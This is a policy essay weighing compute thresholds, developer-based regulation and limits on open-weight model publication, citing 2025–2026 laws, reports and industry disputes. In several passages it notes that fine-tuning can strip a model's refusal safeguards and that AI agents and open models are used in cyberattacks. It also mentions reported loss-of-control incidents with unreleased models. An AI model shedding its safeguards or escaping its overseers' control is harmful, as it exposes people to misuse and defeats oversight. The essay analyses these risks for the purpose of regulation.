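In reinforcement learning, each token of a model's attempts at a problem takes roughly two operations per active parameter to generate and six more to train on. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, that is about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The model would need some 23 trillion tokens of attempts to go from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, about one and a half times the text in its pre-training. Reinforcement learning on a smaller scale would push a model over the threshold only if it was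 already close.

When the original developer keeps training a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. Another company that trains the model further takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute of a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the cutoff.

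The EU rule avoids the problem that the American licensing bills created for small companies that fine-tune very large models. Such a company would almost certainly be exempt in the EU, and the Commission expects that few modifications will reach a third of the original model's compute for now. But the rule is bad at catching small changes that make a model more dangerous. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in controls, and a company can do this with far less than a third of the original compute.

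### How many models cross the lines

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count of the models above a given compute threshold. Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 include about 18 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which also used Epoch AI's data, gave about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. The total cannot have fallen, because a model's training compute does not shrink after release. The later count probably leaves out models with poor compute estimates.

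The true number in late 2026 is therefore likely to be higher than either count. Most leading developers do not publish the parameter and token counts that the formula requires. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training. This lack of disclosure is an argument for a duty to notify, because a government that does not know how many such models exist cannot plan how many people it needs to oversee them.

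Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training released models, and that this share would be divided between large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
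|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast covers models worldwide, including some that will never be sold in Europe or the United States. It also leaves out modified models, which could raise the number. Even so, the number will almost certainly grow. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the world's largest run is only a sixty-fourth the size of the largest three years later. A fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models will then cover dozens that are far behind them. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

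Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would come close to that number. Kumar and Manning expect that a law with a threshold of one-tenth of that run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028.

But a relative threshold would give up some of the certainty that makes compute attractive. A developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, and rivals keep that secret. If the threshold also applied to models already on the market, an old model would no longer be covered once newer ones grew large enough, however dangerous it was. On balance, a fixed number that officials review regularly seems better to me than an automatic formula, provided the reviews happen.

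### A first filter or a measure of danger

Heim and Koessler compare a compute threshold to the way the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a thorough study only if it does. A high reading is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the site is harmful. Similarly, a compute threshold would be used to select models for careful evaluation, and the developer's obligations would depend on the results.

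Tests of a model's abilities would be a better guide to danger than its training compute, but there are far too many models to test them all, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Even Ansari, who argues that training compute no longer determines what the best models can do, accepts compute thresholds as a useful way to screen models before closer study.

A compute threshold can catch a harmless model, which wastes the developer's time and the government's, or miss a dangerous one. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a specialized program for designing drugs. When researchers reversed its goal so that it looked for poisonous molecules, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Programs of this kind can take very little compute to train. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models for a similar reason, but officials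 would have had trouble checking how much of a model's training data was biological.

The objections to compute thresholds are much more serious when compute alone determines the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals for a compute limit that no developer could exceed without a special exception. Under such a rule, a developer would have to abandon a harmless model above the limit, while a rival could release a more dangerous one below it. Heim and Koessler would attach only light, reversible duties to such a crude measure. They would allow some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

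The EU comes fairly close to this. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models, but its developer can rebut the presumption with benchmark results and other evidence. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because the classification depends on what the model can do. The developer must still meet its duties while it waits for a decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

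California's law has neither correction. The figure of 10²⁶ is part of its definition of a frontier model, so a developer above it cannot argue for an exemption and an official cannot add a worrying model below it. California's duties are lighter than Europe's, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer less, but lighter duties do not reduce the harm from missing a dangerous model.

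## The case for covering developers instead of models

California assigns its heavier duties according to a company's revenue. Entity-based regulation, the main rival to licenses, compute thresholds and open-weight rules, takes that idea further by covering a company because of its size, spending or activities, regardless of which models it is training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would use a fact about the developer, such as its yearly research budget, to determine whether the law applies. They would also apply many of the duties to the company as a whole, so that a regulator could ask how it vets employees or protects research secrets. A legislature can adopt either the coverage test or the company-wide duties without the other.

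### Risks outside the model

Some serious failures at an AI company would have nothing to do with the properties of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that discovers a powerful new algorithm but guards it badly, so a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models. A company might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. Rules on how developers test and release models would not address these failures.

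Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In another of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own test, but the agent could get that data by querying the weaker model.

Compute thresholds have a similar weakness because they count each model separately. A company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. In that time it could train 17 models at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each without crossing the American threshold of 10²⁶, even if it then ran them all as one system.

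Internal use is a weaker argument for covering developers, because a law about models can also require testing before internal use. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. Such a test is less useful, though, when the danger depends on how the company uses the model. If a developer sets a model to trade on financial markets, for instance, the risk depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved.

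Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies according to their size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs one by one, because a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous when its maker behaves badly. A closed model resembles the bank's product, because the developer continues to run it, change it and defend its safeguards. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because nothing the developer does later will alter the copies people have downloaded. The analogy therefore supports company-level rules mainly for closed models and for the period before any release.

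### What counts as a new model

Another argument for covering developers is that a rule based on a model's properties soon goes out of date. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047. The model was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it. A test based on the developer's research budget would not have depended on the model's size.

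The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect dozens of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, but many of them will probably come from the same few developers.

A law about models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine the ones they have. S.B. 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything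 it is training, storing or deploying. It might also have to report major decisions likely to raise the risk. The regulator would then not need to decide whether a model is new. This is one of the most practical parts of the proposal, and it would work just as well in a law that used compute to determine which developers it covered.

One objection to capability thresholds is that they give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its model, since finding one would make the law apply.

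### Revenue, spending or computing power

Revenue is the easiest figure to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. But a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion when it had no product. A revenue test would not cover a similar laboratory that raised $5 billion, spent $2 billion a year and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its own research, but had no revenue.

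The sample statute in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before a company trains its first large model.

Companies could try to evade a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. A company could also relabel research as capital investment, but the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* counts AI spending however the accounts classify it. A laboratory that receives free chip time from an investor is a harder case, since it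 may not have "paid or incurred" anything.

A law could instead count the computing power a company owns. That would cover cloud companies that only rent out chips, and miss a laboratory that rents every chip it uses. Counting only what a company spends on compute for its own AI research would avoid both mistakes.

The table applies these tests to four invented companies. The frugal developer has little revenue and has trained a strong model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

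| Test | Laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year | Supermarket chain trying out AI | Cloud company that only rents out chips | Frugal developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| General-purpose AI research above $1 billion a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large stock of its own AI chips | Not covered if it rents | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
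| S.B. 53 (compute, then revenue) | Basic duties only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The California report's objections

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable", for three reasons. A small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, as DeepSeek did. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count. And a threshold based on company-wide figures can cover huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

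A test based on AI spending largely answers the points about head count and other industries, because it counts only money spent on AI. Bommasani and colleagues leave room for such a test, since they warn against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the industry. Spending also does fairly well on the practical criteria they propose for any threshold. A developer knows its budget before training starts, and an auditor can check the accounts. Spending does less well on ease of measurement, because companies would disagree about which salaries and experiments count as general-purpose AI research.

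A $1 billion annual spending threshold could still miss a developer that builds a strong model cheaply, such as DeepSeek. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting the computing power to train DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $2.3 million, though the company's whole research budget must have been larger. DeepSeek-V3 is below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds, so this gap is not a reason to prefer them.

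The report's general advice was to match the threshold to the rule's purpose. Revenue or head count suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse.

### California's hybrid

S.B. 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law and the Illinois bill have the same structure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that the Illinois bill has since become law.

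Every frontier developer must publish reports on its new models, but these need only contain basic facts such as a model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also have a safety framework that covers cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of internal use. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The duties on large developers are the company-wide kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan favor, and in California they depend on revenue.

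The compute threshold excludes the supermarket chain, which answers one of the California report's objections. But the invented laboratory has almost no duties. Although it is a frontier developer, it never has to publish a report because it never releases a model. Because it has no revenue, it doesn't need a safety framework or have to send summaries about internal use. It still may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents, but the law defines most of these by the injury or other harm they cause.

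This seems to be a flaw in the measure, not a deliberate exemption. S.B. 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions annually, starting by January 2027, so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $5 billion is plainly well-resourced, and a spending test would cover it.

Congress has also had trouble covering such a laboratory. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, set a minimum of $50 million in revenue even for basic frontier developers. The laboratory would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act removed that minimum and added a spending test. But its July version applied the heavier duties only to companies with both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue, so the laboratory would still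 have had only the basic ones. A spending test closes this gap only if high spending alone is enough to trigger the heavier duties.

### Three difficult cases

A spending test does not cover a ten-person company that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model. S.B. 53 probably doesn't either, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Like the EU's one-third rule, this requirement exempts companies that make harmless changes to a model, but also a company that removes the model's safeguards and publishes the result.

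Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-level rules may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer to this problem. Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. The California legislature likewise acknowledged in S.B. 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A company-level rule still applies to a large developer that publishes the original weights, and it could require the developer to consider what others might do with them.

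The sample statute would cover a phone maker that spent $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose models, even if the models were mediocre. If the duties are to write reports and keep good security, the waste is modest, because the company can afford them and outsiders cannot know how weak its unreleased models are. If the duties include constant inspection, they also take up the time of the government's few experts. The sample statute has no procedure for exempting such a company, though a legislature could let the company present evidence that its models are weak, as the EU does for models above its compute threshold. The statute would not cover a carmaker that spent the same amount on self-driving software, because the definition includes only research on models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

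A foreign developer is the hardest case for company-level rules. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that sells access to American customers. But American officials could not easily check its research budget, inspect its offices or question its staff, and a company with no American assets could ignore a fine. Rules about models have an advantage here because officials can test a downloadable model wherever it was made, and they can penalize American businesses for using it, as they would under Hadfield's proposed registry.

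### What it would replace

Entity-based regulation is a direct alternative only to the compute threshold, since both determine whom a law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it as a framework that leaves the duties open. A light version would require companies only to disclose their riskiest activities and perhaps to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Under a strict version, the government could supervise AI laboratories as closely as nuclear power plants, which need operating licenses and undergo continuous inspection. A law that covers developers can therefore include licensing, as the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 did, and it can restrict the publication of weights. Lawmakers who choose to cover developers still have to decide whether either measure is wise.

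A law that covers developers could still use a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, a law that covers any company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and regulates the company's activities as a whole. Such a law would fully cover the laboratory with no revenue, without requiring anyone to audit its research budget. It would miss the company with 17 smaller models, unless the legislature also covered any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research.

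## The cases for and against restricting open weights

The main reason to restrict the publication of model weights is that nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. Most rules for AI models depend on somebody being able to act after a release. Opponents of restriction reply that open weights let researchers, small companies and foreign governments do things that no closed service allows, and that they often add less danger than critics assume.

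### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes five differences between open-weight and closed models. More people can get an open-weight model, they can customize it more deeply, and they can run it on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot take the model back or easily see what people do with it.

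People who hold a model's weights can customize it, which includes undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that this takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Customers who may fine-tune a closed model can also weaken its refusals, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but its developer can close their accounts.

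Monitoring an open-weight model is difficult but not always impossible. A platform that hosts models for customers knows which ones it is running and could work with their developers to detect abuse. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine this way, and a careful criminal would run it there. The largest open models need specialized hardware, so not everyone can run them privately.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication cannot be reversed. Suppose that publishing a model would give the public $20 million in benefits a month, and that there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a hidden ability that would cause $10 billion of harm, making the expected harm $200 million. Waiting six months costs $120 million in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile if testers are sure to find the ability in that time. If they have only a 50 percent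 chance of finding it, waiting prevents $100 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. Waiting prevents even less harm if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

The case for restriction is strongest when the worst outcome is catastrophic, testers are good, and no similar model is about to appear. The public also loses less from a delay in releasing the weights if the developer offers the model as a closed service, because people get some of the benefits while the developer can still withdraw it.

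### Evidence of misuse

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sexual images made without the consent of the people they depict. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerably to this risk, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no technical skill. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery. The charity has observed that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the models work offline, where nobody can moderate them.

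A frontier AI law would do little about this. Many of the image models involved run on a phone or a laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues think that stopping the spread of these models is generally infeasible. They favor action against models tailored to this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

Cyberattacks are more relevant to frontier models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed ones, which gave attackers more options outside monitored services. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarizes *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November post on attacks by AI agents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were taking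 software frameworks that security professionals had built for authorized testing and combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to other companies' models. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

The NCSC said the attackers' tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency judged that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

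This is good evidence that criminals use open models in real attacks, but weaker evidence for restricting them, because the agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers.

### The marginal-risk test on one cyber case

Whether open models have made the world more dangerous depends on what attackers could do without them. The risk that open models add is called marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it. They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six of the studies. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they may still be right.

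Their cyber example is automated vulnerability detection, in which a program searches other software for flaws that an attacker could use. Their answers in 2024 were roughly as follows:

1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws automatically.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs one usable flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
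3. Describe the existing defenses. Organizations use several layers of protection, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with one. It was also unclear how much a closed model's developer could have done, because a request to find flaws looks much the same from a security team as from a criminal.
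5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. Language models were already helping fuzzers examine more of a program's code, and defenders can inspect their own systems more easily than attackers can.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep better access to the latest tools and invest in using them, and better models must not tip the balance sharply toward attackers.

Based on these answers, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. Two of the answers look much weaker at the end of 2026. Attackers now use open models, so the lack of known cases in 2024 is no longer reassuring. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, a law and security publication, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with two leading closed models on structured cyber tasks. It was not as good at discovering and exploiting flaws, the ability at issue in this example, but newer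 open models have appeared since. The assumption about the balance between attackers and defenders is also in doubt. Martin reports that David Chismon, a co-author of the NCSC post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The marginal risk of open weights is probably no longer low, though its size depends on what attackers would do without open models. Suppose a country suffers 100 serious attacks a month without AI and 160 with it. If a complete ban on open models led most attackers to use resellers, and the number fell only to 140, the marginal risk of open weights would be 20 attacks a month, a third of the 60 that AI added. Nobody has published a real estimate of this kind.

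Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its results also depend on the baseline. If an official compares each new open model with the one before it, every release may seem to add little risk, even when ten releases together add a great deal. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, but it would also attribute to the tenth model risks that the first nine had already created.

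### What openness provides

Independent research is one of the strongest arguments for open weights. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally and to do several kinds of security research. A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate work, such as simulations of online behavior that have to include abusive posts. When a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). But some research, such as finding out where a model's biases come from, also requires the model's training data, which few developers of open models share.

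Open weights also increase competition. Any company with enough servers can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that rivalry among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A business can use a cheap specialized model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. However, Kapoor and colleagues do not expect open models to do much to reduce concentration among chip makers, and they note that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

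An open model may appeal to a government or a hospital because it offers independence. The institution can run the model on its own computers, keep confidential data there, and decide what the model should refuse to do. In 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Foreign customers that relied on either model had no say in the matter, whereas customers using a downloaded model could have kept working.

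That independence is incomplete if nearly all the good open models come from one country. The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, and that independent tests found their models' safeguards much easier to bypass than those of American models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would make this worse, because other countries would keep using open models and would have only Chinese ones.

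One argument against restricting open weights is that defenders of computer systems need tools as good as the attackers' tools. The programmer antirez argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss some flaws they could otherwise fix if they are not admitted to a company's cyber program. Determined attackers, meanwhile, can get access to strong closed models or train open ones further. Constellation Research lists a report that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, to defend itself against an attack by an AI agent.

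This argument is much stronger for software than for biology. A maintainer who finds a flaw can often fix it within days, and users can install the fix at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers far more than defenders. The direct evidence on biology is thin and partly out of date. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information, but today's models are far more capable.

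### Rules between a ban and free publication

A legislature does not have to choose between banning open weights and ignoring them.

| Rule | What the developer may do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Never publish the weights of a covered model | Stops harmless models too |
| Testing before release | Publish after completing the required tests | Does not stop a dangerous release unless the model also has to pass |
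| Conditions at a capability threshold | Publish freely below a measured level of danger, and above it only after meeting set conditions | Depends on tests that may miss an ability |
| Staged release | Publish after a period of closed or limited access | Delays the benefits, and somebody may leak the weights |
| Safe harbor | Publish on agreed terms and receive legal protection in return | Developers can decline |
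| Public support | Publish and receive public money if the model meets safety criteria | Costs a lot and restricts nobody |

Few prominent participants in the debate want a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, for example, takes a neutral position. It doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but sees no need for an immediate ban while closed models are ahead and can give some warning of what is coming.

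Tests for open models have to differ from tests for closed ones. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 dangerous questions with its safeguards in place and 80 without them. The developer of a closed service can reasonably argue that the lower figure is closer to what most of its customers will experience. For published weights, regulators should look at the higher figure, because somebody will remove the safeguards. A model could therefore pass as a closed service and fail as an open one, even if the law applied the same standard to both. Testing open models without their safeguards also gives developers a reason to look for ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on training methods that might make open models safer.

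In a staged release, the developer might start with a closed service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if no serious problem has appeared. Each stage produces evidence about the model's risks while the developer can still withhold the weights from the public. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November. But limited access can fail. Meta restricted the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved users in 2023, and copies soon circulated publicly.

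American policy has so far favored monitoring open weights over restricting them. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported on open weights after receiving more than 330 public comments. It recommended no immediate restriction but did not rule out a later one. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* describes the agency's plan to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if warranted. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It left the decision to publish with the developer and called on the government to create a supportive environment for such models.

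A law can also discourage developers from publishing weights without mentioning publication. Fenwick gives the example of California's S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to guard against unsafe modifications by others and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. A developer could not easily know what these duties meant for weights it had published for others to modify.

The EU instead gave open models a partial exemption. Developers do not have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights under a free and open-source license, along with information about the model's design and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, which is below the EU's compute threshold, could therefore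 qualify, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is above it, normally could not.

The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal would use an antitrust safe harbor to get more open releases. American labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, the proposal would require labs that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The idea is attractive because it offers something to both sides. Its success would depend on how much the labs value the protection, since they could refuse the deal and keep their weights private. A lab that would rather not publish would also have little reason to mind if its model failed the evaluation.

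Hedlin proposes that the government promise developers a fixed sum, perhaps tens of billions of dollars in total, for American open-weight models that meet performance and safety criteria. This could attract investment to developers who struggle to raise money for a product they give away. It would not stop a developer who does not want the money from publishing a dangerous model.

### The dispute of July 2026

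On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet. It came close enough to the best American models to alarm officials in Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's leading models to build Kimi K3. It also reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on a trade blacklist the year before, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a license.

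On July 24 a group of companies led by Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers with 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked the government not to respond with a prohibition, and to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation abroad. They argued that closed models are not safe by default, since people can steal or misuse them, and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

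OpenAI and Google signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* within days. The August version has more than 200 names, but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's signature surprised some people because Axios had reported, two days before the letter appeared, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. The Decoder wrote afterward that OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against them.

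In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not help much, because the ban would be unlikely to cover criminals and the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that China never publishes. Anthropic asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

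Critics thought this would have much the same effect as a ban. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company just wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. The criticism is partly right about the effect. Amodei wrote that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, so successfully restricting it would leave the public with weaker Chinese open models. A strict test could also block the strongest open models altogether, because a model is more likely to fail without its safeguards. But the chip and distillation measures would apply equally to closed Chinese models, and a test would not affect an open model without dangerous abilities.

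Other critics focused on motives. Masnick noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which leading companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but expected restrictions to favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The letter's supporters have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and several signatories earn money by hosting them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. Self-interest this widespread doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

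The two sides are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Both reject a ban, and both want targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They disagree mainly about timing. The letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants models tested before they can cause any. Waiting for evidence is defensible for ordinary cybercrime, since the attacks so far are mostly preventable and defenders can adapt. But if a model might help cause a pandemic, evidence of harm would come too late, because the weights would already be public. Amodei accepts that effective tests would need to be global and include China, which makes the proposal much harder to carry out than a domestic law.

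### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which is a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing something. Requiring a license to publish model weights is a prior restraint if weights are speech, but an ordinary product rule if they are more like a machine part. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech.

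Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against publishing weights with dangerous abilities would target what the weights do, not any message in them. Courts have allowed such restrictions even on source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

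An essay on the other side, also in Lawfare, argues that developers build language models out of human expression, so the models have a claim to be "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. There is some precedent for caution in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a panel of federal judges struck down a licensing rule for publishing encryption source code, though the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

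The argument from function seems the better defense of a narrow rule about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the government would have the same reason to restrict the weights whatever opinions appeared in the model's output. The argument would not protect a rule against Chinese models that spread propaganda, since that rule objects to the content of the output.

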